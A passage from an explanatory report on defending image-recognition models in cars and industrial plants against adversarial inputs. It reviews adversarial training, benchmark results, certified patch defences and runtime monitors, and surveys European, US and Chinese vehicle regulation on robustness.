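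Many plants also change slowly. The simulated water network took readings every 15 minutes, which leaves time for detailed checks or for sending someone to look at a tank, while a car may have only a second or two to brake. This slowness also helps attackers. Erba and colleagues' method that requires knowledge of the detector took about two seconds per set of readings on a laptop, which is fast enough here but would be too slow for a car's camera. Pasikhani and colleagues add that the normal variation of mixing and filtering processes can hide small delays that might be obvious in a fast machine.

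Practising an attack is riskier against an industrial plant than against a car. Someone who wants to mislead a car can buy the same model and test stickers in private. Erba and colleagues assume that an outsider can't query a plant's detector at all, because a failed attempt could raise the alarm.

Plants contain decades-old devices that cannot encrypt messages or verify who sent them, so an intruder on the network can set a false reading to an exact value. This gives the attacker more control than a printed pattern in front of a camera does. Replacing old equipment takes years. The manufacturer of the safety controllers in the Triton attack fixed the weakness in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that vulnerable versions were still in use.

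Plants also differ more than cars of the same model do, so an attack is harder to reuse. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade, and Langner concludes that this change alone would have made Stuxnet's pressure attack useless. He still expects imitators, because the general method of taking over a controller and feeding it false readings does not depend on the type of plant.

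## How well can a model be defended against manipulated inputs?

Camera images can't be checked against physical equations, so much of a car's defence against manipulated images has to come from the model itself. Developers can train the model to resist perturbations, prove limits on how a perturbation can affect it, or surround it with filters and monitors. These defences assume clean training data and intact weights, which need separate checks.

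### Training on the worst case

While ordinary training makes the loss small on the training images as they are, adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a set limit. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the usual formula:

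minimise over *w*: E[ max *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), *y* ) ]

E is the average over the training images *x* with their correct labels *y*, and the maximum is over all perturbations *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

For each batch of images, the training program first runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent, to find perturbations that make the loss large. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Old perturbations lose their effect as the weights change, so the program has to compute new ones for each batch. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

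The attack only estimates the maximum, because it may miss the worst perturbation. A model can therefore learn to resist the attack used in training and still fail against a better one.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by robust accuracy, the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. In its best-known ranking, which uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. The top model correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of images under attack, compared with 94.78% and 0% for an undefended model. The best robust accuracy is about 30 percentage points higher than the 44.04% achieved by the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues.

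Progress on this ranking has slowed, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a model from 2024 first. That model needed 300 million synthetic training images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the model, predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% no matter how large the network and its training data become. A small test suggested that people would also reach only about 90%. This was because some of the attacks had altered the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so not every remaining error is a failure of the model.

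### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The leaderboard understates how much accuracy a model loses when it is made robust. Its top model is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images than the undefended one, but that undefended model is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from RobustBench with the most accurate ordinary model on record and with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

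| Images and attack limit | Defended models | Their average ordinary accuracy | Points below the best ordinary model | Points below a matching design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

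The last column is the better measure of how much the defence itself reduces accuracy, because the other comparison also reflects differences in network design. It is still approximate, since Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design of about half the models and used a related design instead. The strongest defences reduce accuracy less. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models are on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

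Losing even a few percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images matters in a car, because nearly all the images it processes are unaltered. A defence that prevents a rare attack but causes more errors every day could make the car less safe overall.

### From small photographs to roads

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. Each shows a single object, which the model only has to assign to one of ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. A driving system has to find small objects in a much larger image and distinguish signs that differ by one digit. Robustness is harder to achieve with more classes. The average robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 53% on CIFAR-10 but 32% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

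The attack limit also excludes most roadside attacks. A black sticker on a white sign can change the pixels it covers by more than 200 brightness steps while leaving the others unchanged. A model's resistance to a change of eight steps across the whole image is weak evidence that it will resist the sticker.

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate in bad weather. *RobustBench*, the software package by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that accompanies the leaderboard, gives an example with 1,000 images in heavy simulated fog. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Those three models are from 2019 and 2020, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a carmaker would have to test each kind of weather separately. Scores for single images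 also don't measure what the vehicle does with a series of detections, such as storing a sign in spatial memory.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many published defences failed soon after publication because they made gradients useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, but the network itself is as vulnerable as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then make changes large enough to alter the rounded values.

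Overconfidence can also hide a network's gradients. If a developer multiplies all the network's raw scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the winning class gets a probability of almost exactly 1. The loss is then so close to zero that the computer may round its gradient to zero. Random changes to the input also hide the gradient, because each calculation gives a different answer. Attackers can overcome this by averaging over many random draws.

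Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation for each input. They argue that, without a mathematical guarantee, defences that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder.

Some defences that meet the rules did not work either. Four published defences on the leaderboard have a robust accuracy below 2%, although they correctly classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images.

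### Attacks fitted to the defence

An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which recommends using adaptive attacks, trying a variety of methods, and checking that each attack ran long enough to stop improving.

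Adaptive attacks take skill and time, so Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a standard test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary loss.
- The second aims at particular wrong classes. Its loss depends on ratios between the differences in raw scores, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 has no effect on it.
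- The third searches for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- The fourth, Square Attack, changes square blocks at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 defended models. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), they found that the published robustness figures were often more than ten percentage points too high.

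A fixed test can still miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. The leaderboard shows this for three defences that add a component to an existing robust model. Two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the third adds a block based on differential equations.

| Added component | Existing model alone | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
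|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation block, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seems to improve the model when robustness is measured with AutoAttack alone. Each combination does slightly worse than the model it builds on against the best known attack, so the apparent gain came from attacks that failed for reasons other than greater robustness. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so he lists the first combination as the most robust on CIFAR-10, whereas RobustBench ranks it second.

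Failed attacks cannot prove that a model is robust, no matter how many are tried. A robustness score such as 73.71% is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness means having a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer, rather than relying on failed attacks as evidence. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues gave a firm mathematical basis in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

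Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. With two classes, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time, about 1.28.

The formula is easiest to understand for a flat boundary between the classes. If the image is a distance *d* from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability Φ(*d*/*σ*). Setting this equal to *p* gives *d* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*). An attacker who moves the image that far towards the boundary puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so with any other shape the attacker must move the image at least as far.

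With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. The leaderboard allows each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image to shift by up to 8/255, so a perturbation can have a length of up to √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. The certified radius is less than a fifth of that length. A perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about one and a half brightness steps.

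Certifying a radius of 1.74 with the same noise would require the model to misclassify no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. Stronger noise would lower the required *p*, to 0.96 at *σ* = 1, but noise that strong is as large as the whole range from black to white and would hide most of a small picture.

The method is also slow. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, and has to use a cautious estimate for the guarantee to hold. Even if every copy gets the same label, it takes about 3,000 copies to be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.999.

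Another approach trains a network so that a program can calculate firm limits on its outputs. One such network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and its accuracy under the best known attack is 32.64%, so its true robustness is known almost exactly. But it correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images.

### Guarantees against stickers

Smoothing is designed for changes of limited total size, so it suits faint noise better than a sticker. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, is instead designed for an attacker who can change anything within one small square of the image. It covers parts of the image with masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the square, wherever it is.

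The guarantee applies if the model labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that hides the patch makes the image identical to the clean image with that mask, so the model gives the right label and keeps giving it when the system adds any second mask. If some other mask produces a wrong label, adding the mask that hides the patch changes it to the right one. Only the right label stays the same under every second mask, so the system can recognise it even if most single masks give the wrong one.

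Traffic signs are a difficult case because a mask large enough to hide a sticker can also hide the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With two normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. In the smaller network, a single mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, but one over the centre caused 50–59%. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

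Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. The certified share rose to 53.5% for one network and 60.0% for the other. The masking procedure stayed the same, so the proof still holds.

| Larger network | Unaltered signs | Signs with a computed patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training, no defence | 99.2% | 76.6% | – |
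| Normal training, PatchCleanser | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| Training with masks, PatchCleanser | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

The middle column is weaker evidence than the certified share, because the researchers computed the patches against the undefended network. All the patches were digital. The guarantee covers only one small square, so it would not apply to the two printed bars that misled sign readers at close range in an earlier experiment, which covered about 19% of the sign.

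With 36 masks, certification takes 666 runs of the network per image, and classifying an image can take nearly as many. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single round of masks that covers each possible patch position several times. It reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

This higher score warrants caution because the system could still return a wrong label. In the tests, six masks cover each position, and if the predictions disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times. A wrong label would also appear six times if the patch misled the network under exactly six of the other masks, and covering every position does not rule this out. A single round is also not necessarily faster, since by the paper's formula an image 224 pixels wide with a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel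 masks needs at least 1,176 masks.

These scores count certificates for clean test images, but the sign in front of a car may already have a patch on it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that if a patch has changed the network's answer, the usual masking test can't certify the image, even when the defence recovers the right label. Their method checks combinations of up to four masks and can certify some of these images. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide, and for the rest a car would have no guarantee that its answer was right.

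### Filters and monitors around the model

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and process its inputs. Median blurring replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated changes but keeps edges. Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values. Random resizing and padding shift a pattern away from the pixels it was computed for. A diffusion model can redraw the image as a similar, natural-looking one. An attacker who knows the filter can include it in the optimisation, just as they can include changes in distance and light.

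Other defences try to detect the patch itself. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews several, including one that searches for regions with unusually irregular detail and reportedly detects 90% of patches. Patches designed to look like ordinary logos or dirt would probably be harder to find this way.

Checks across frames rely on real objects moving smoothly. If an attack suddenly makes a car 15 metres ahead appear 49 metres away, and the camera takes 20 frames a second, the car would have to be moving at almost 700 metres per second. A monitor can reject such a jump with simple arithmetic, but it is less likely to detect an error that grows slowly. The CAP-Attack, which alters the image of the vehicle ahead, adapts its pattern from one frame to the next, which helps keep the false distance consistent.

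A system can also compare a sign with earlier pictures of the same place. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that one such method, Time-Travel, detected every recent adversarial sign it was tested on. But it needs a past image, so it can't verify a newly installed sign, and it could flag a genuine new speed limit as an attack.

Runtime monitors watch the system as it operates and intervene when something looks wrong, for example by slowing the car or switching to a different sensor. False alarms limit how sensitive they can be. At 20 frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand raises a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Requiring three suspicious frames in a row would reduce this to one false alarm in about a year and a half of continuous driving if the errors were independent, but they are not, because a strange shadow or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession.

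### Defences tested on driving software

Chen and colleagues compared several of these defences on two driving tasks. The model used by openpilot estimated the distance to the vehicle ahead in recorded videos, and the detector YOLOv8 looked for stop signs in photographs. The attacks ranged from random noise to Auto-PGD, an automated form of projected gradient descent.

The table shows the average distance error in metres when Auto-PGD altered the part of the image containing the vehicle ahead. A positive error means the vehicle seemed farther away than it was, and a negative error means it seemed closer.

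| Defence | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 | – |
| Median blurring | 25.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.9 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | About 20 ms |
| Random changes | 5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 | None |
| Diffusion model | 5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 | 1–2 seconds |

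Without a defence, the model placed nearby vehicles more than 30 metres too far away, which could keep a car from braking. Random changes reduced this error but made distant vehicles seem much too close, which could cause needless braking. Adversarial training gave the most even results against Auto-PGD and added no delay. But with random noise on the image, the retrained model placed vehicles 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close, compared with an error of 0.14 metres for the original model.

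Training on one attack did not reliably protect against another. The original stop-sign detector scored 72.7% on a standard measure of detection quality when attacked with the fast gradient sign method. After training on RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, it scored 40.8% against the same method.

In the stop-sign tests, Auto-PGD, normally one of the strongest attacks, left the undefended detector with a score of 95.1%, while random noise lowered it to 70.5%. An optimised attack that does less harm than noise has probably not worked properly, so withstanding it is weak evidence that a defence works. Chen and colleagues also appear to have computed the attack images in advance instead of fitting them to each defence. The results show which defences fail against attackers who do not adapt, but they probably overstate how well the others would withstand attackers who do.

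### Time, coverage and cost in a vehicle

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score for judging whether a defence suits an autonomous system. They rate each defence from 0 to 1 on its speed, its ability to handle new attacks, how well people can understand its output, and how little computing power it needs. The score is the average of these ratings multiplied by five. They scored 30 defences, six of which appear below. The distances are calculated from the reported times.

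| Defence | Time | Distance travelled at 100 km/h | New attacks | Economy | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and refilling patches by context | 11 ms | 0.3 m | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Checking motion against physics | 9 ms | 0.3 m | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Finding patches by irregular detail | 54 ms | 1.5 m | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Detecting and completing patched areas | 143 ms | 4 m | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Directing a sign reader's attention | 89 ms | 2.5 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
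| Redrawing the image with a diffusion model | 2.3 s | 64 m | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

The speeds rule out redrawing every image by diffusion, consistent with the delay Chen and colleagues measured. Most of the other methods could run in a car, at least on images already flagged as suspicious. The review rates adversarial training highly for speed, since the most demanding part happens before the car is on the road, but poorly for resource use and coverage of new attacks.

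The times come from different hardware, but the totals are even less reliable because they depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. PatchCleanser's total of 4.5 is based on a time of 18 milliseconds and a certified accuracy of 83.9%. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, 83.9% is its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, and its certified accuracy is 62.1%. The time also seems too short, since it would allow only 0.03 milliseconds for each of 666 runs. The review gives PatchCleanser full marks for handling new attacks, although it states elsewhere that such guarantees hold only for attacks within fixed limits. Reducing its marks for speed and new attacks to 0.25 each would lower the total to 2.5.

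The score also leaves out how many attacks a defence stops, how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and whether anyone has tested it with an adaptive attack. A fast filter that uses few resources could therefore score highly and still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

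## What must manufacturers prove about resistance to these attacks?

Vehicle rules in Europe and the United States set no minimum score for resistance to adversarial examples. The European rules mainly require manufacturers to identify risks, treat them, monitor and report, rather than to pass a test in which someone tries the attack and the car has to behave correctly.

A manufacturer can meet a process requirement even if a sticker can still mislead its car, as long as the authority accepts how the company assessed and treated the risk. It can also pass a test by tuning the car to that test, without having a process for finding other weaknesses.

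### Cybersecurity and updates under UN rules

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions for this type approval. In the EU, it has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

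The authority first checks that the manufacturer has a cybersecurity management system, meaning procedures that cover development, production and the years until the last vehicle of the type is no longer in use. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The authority then examines the vehicle type. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take proportionate measures and do its own testing, which must be "appropriate and sufficient", a phrase the regulation doesn't define further.

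The authority must also test a vehicle to check whether the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The test uses a sample focused on the risks rated high in the risk assessment, so if a manufacturer rates stickers on signs as a low risk, the authority may never test that attack.

An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider. It covers the logic domain well, with entries for fabricated updates, software altered before the update process begins, stolen signing keys and compromised parts from suppliers. It also lists the use of cryptographic algorithms that will soon be obsolete, which matters if the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 affect a scheme used in cars.

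The annex mentions neither poisoned training data nor altered road signs. Its closest entries cover interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect, with the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The more convincing reading is that the regulation covers stickers on signs, because the assessment must include "any other relevant risk" and researchers have published sticker attacks since 2018. A manufacturer could argue that such stickers are outside the regulation, which defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Even if the regulation covers them, how much protection is enough remains unclear.

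UN Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for software updates. The system must track software versions, protect updates against tampering and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. A UN draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, applies this to learned models. Regulated safety systems do not learn while on the road, and retraining one creates a new version that the manufacturer must validate again before sending it to cars.

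### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for a regulation on systems that drive without a human, but it was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. An official of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

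The manufacturer will have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver and that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the draft relies more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests.

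The comparison with a human driver could set a demanding standard for adversarial signs. People still read these signs correctly, so a car that drives past an adversarial stop sign does worse than a competent driver, who would stop. But if authorities compare safety over all driving, a manufacturer could argue that a rare attack matters less than a lower rate of ordinary crashes.

### The AI Act and its exemption for vehicles

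*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should take measures to prevent.

The article sets no numerical threshold. It requires such measures "where appropriate", and they must suit the risks and circumstances. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also provides for benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to inform these by connecting the legal terms with machine-learning research.

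Cars are largely exempt because, under Article 2, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to AI in products such as type-approved vehicles. These provisions require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, into account when it writes future technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Until such a rule exists, Article 15 does not directly bind the maker of a type-approved car. One place the Commission could add such requirements is its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predate the Act.

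The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for the products in Annex I. The exemption for cars does not end on either date.

The first date matters more for power grids and waterworks, because Annex III includes AI safety components in the supply of electricity and water. Article 15 will therefore apply directly to some of the plants that attackers might target. It will probably not apply to learned attack detectors, because the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity.

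### The United States and China

US manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle type before sale. None of these standards tests resistance to adversarial examples. The United States helped draft a global technical regulation on automated driving, the counterpart to the UN regulation. Countries that endorse it are expected to start a national process for adopting it but can still decide against adoption, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

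Federal policy in 2026 has mainly aimed to reduce regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 rules on 3 June to remove obsolete text from the safety standards. The agency also requested a three-year renewal of its incident reporting for automated driving and driver assistance, in what it describes as a streamlined form. Manufacturers' strongest federal duty applies after sale, when they must recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

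China's binding standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no such help within their operating conditions. According to IGARR's *China* (2026), the standard combines safety-case assessment with conformity tests. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also carry out simulation, field and road tests. The required tests will reveal a weakness to stickers on signs only if they include altered signs.

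Neither the Chinese standard nor the new UN regulation covers ordinary driver assistance, so most of the production cars that researchers have misled with signs and tape would fall outside both.

### What the voluntary standards add

Two voluntary standards describe in more detail how to do the work. The requirements of Regulation 155 map closely onto one of them, ISO/SAE 21434, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In this standard's method for assessing threats, engineers identify what needs protection, work out how an attacker could reach it, rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack, and then decide how to treat the risk.

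A sticker on a stop sign could cause severe harm, but the feasibility of the attack is debatable. It needs no access to the car, which supports a high feasibility rating. A manufacturer could argue for a low rating by citing the low average success rate in tests on production cars, but that average is a poor predictor of the success rate on any one car model.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It adds guidance on training data, requirements for learned components and the evidence that those components are safe enough. It mainly covers unintended errors, so a manufacturer needs both standards to cover an attack on a model. Neither standard sets a pass mark for robustness.

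Authorities also lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI, according to a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. The UN working group founded in response is still drafting a reference document, which lists data poisoning, lack of robustness and insufficient test coverage among the risks. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* gives June 2027 as the latest delivery date the group has requested.

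### One sticker under each set of rules

Suppose a researcher finds a sticker that prevents a car already on sale from detecting stop signs that people can still read. The table shows what each set of rules would require.

| Rules | Before sale | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Assess the risk, if relevant; take and test proportionate measures | Respond within a reasonable time; report at least once a year |
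| UN Regulation 156 | Have a controlled process for updates | Use it to install a retrained and revalidated sign reader |
| UN automated driving regulation, once in force | Show in the safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Monitor the system in use and report safety problems |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No direct duty for a type-approved car | No direct duty for a type-approved car |
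| United States | Certify the car against standards that do not test altered signs | Recall the car if the weakness is a safety defect; report incidents covered by NHTSA's rules |
| China, GB 44721-2026, from July 2027 | Submit a safety case; carry out simulation, field and road tests | Continue safety assurance over the product's life |

Regulation 155 sets the most specific duties after a new threat is discovered. The manufacturer must check whether its measures still work against the threat, and the authority can demand a remedy. If the response is insufficient, the authority can withdraw the company's certificate, and the vehicle type may lose its approval as a result. The car must also record data that help investigators analyse attacks, which could matter if the sticker is gone by the time they investigate.

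It is less clear whether the researcher's finding counts as a reportable cybersecurity problem under the automated driving regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to widen the definition from a compromised control unit to any identified threat to a safety-relevant control unit. A sticker changes the control unit's input without compromising the unit, so the wider definition fits better.

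### What a test at type approval could contain

Existing approval tests treat the vehicle as a black box and check for minimum levels of safety, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The centre argues that testing must change to cover AI's weaknesses. In its demonstration, a sticker on a stop sign made a sign-recognition system report the end of a speed limit.

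Dede and colleagues produced two other errors by altering images. In one, a faint perturbation made a sign reader detect more than 100 signs in an image that contained two. In the other, a change that looked like a sticker caused a "keep right" sign to be misread as "priority road". The researchers recommend validating both models and data throughout the lifecycle, securing the supply chain and practising incident response.

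Neither report sets out a complete approval test, but their experiments and recommendations suggest four parts:

- **Records:** The authority checks where the training data and any pretrained models came from, and whether anyone could have altered them.
- **Attacks on the model:** Testers with access to the weights try to hide signs, create false ones and change one sign into another.
- **Attacks on the car:** Testers print the most successful patterns and drive towards them on a track at different speeds and in different light. They record whether the car stops at the line.
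- **Repetition:** The manufacturer repeats the tests after retraining the model and when researchers publish a relevant new attack.

Manufacturers may be reluctant to hand over their models' weights. Regulation 155 already requires them to give authorities enough information to carry out its checks, even if that information is a trade secret, and requires authorities to keep it confidential.

The number of test drives limits what the track test can establish. If a car stops at every altered sign in *n* independent approaches, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *r* when (1 − *r*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Showing a failure rate below 10% therefore takes 29 approaches without a failure, and showing one below 1% takes 299. The result holds only for the patterns and conditions tested, and an attacker will look for others.

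### For and against a fixed pass mark

A fixed pass mark would give authorities a clear reason to refuse approval. Without one, they have to judge whether a manufacturer's measures are proportionate, and different authorities may judge differently. Regulation 155 requires each authority to tell the others what minimum performance levels it applies, and provides a way to settle disagreements, but it does not set the levels. A common pass mark would also let buyers compare cars and prevent manufacturers from seeking approval from the most lenient authority.

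The main argument against a pass mark is that manufacturers would design for the test. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* describes this problem in consumer crash-avoidance tests, where a system tuned to narrow test conditions can score highly but do worse after small, realistic changes to those conditions. Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, has therefore added variations to its 2026 tests. Deliberate attacks make the problem worse, because an attacker can study the published test and avoid the patterns it covers. Benchmark scores have overstated the robustness of several defended models for a similar reason. A high pass mark could also push manufacturers towards defences that make the model less accurate on ordinary roads.

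These objections are stronger against a rule that specifies the attacks than against one that specifies the outcome. An outcome-based rule could require the car to stop at a stop sign that people can read, set a maximum failure rate, and let independent testers choose new attacks each time. It could set a separate limit for errors on unaltered signs. The manufacturer could meet these limits with a better model, a map or another sensor.

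The difficulty of such a test would still depend on the testers' skill, so the same car might pass at one laboratory and fail at another. Authorities could make results more consistent by sharing successful attacks confidentially. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group on automated driving has asked for a mandate to prepare further amendments to its regulation, with final drafts due by January 2029. Those amendments could add such a test.
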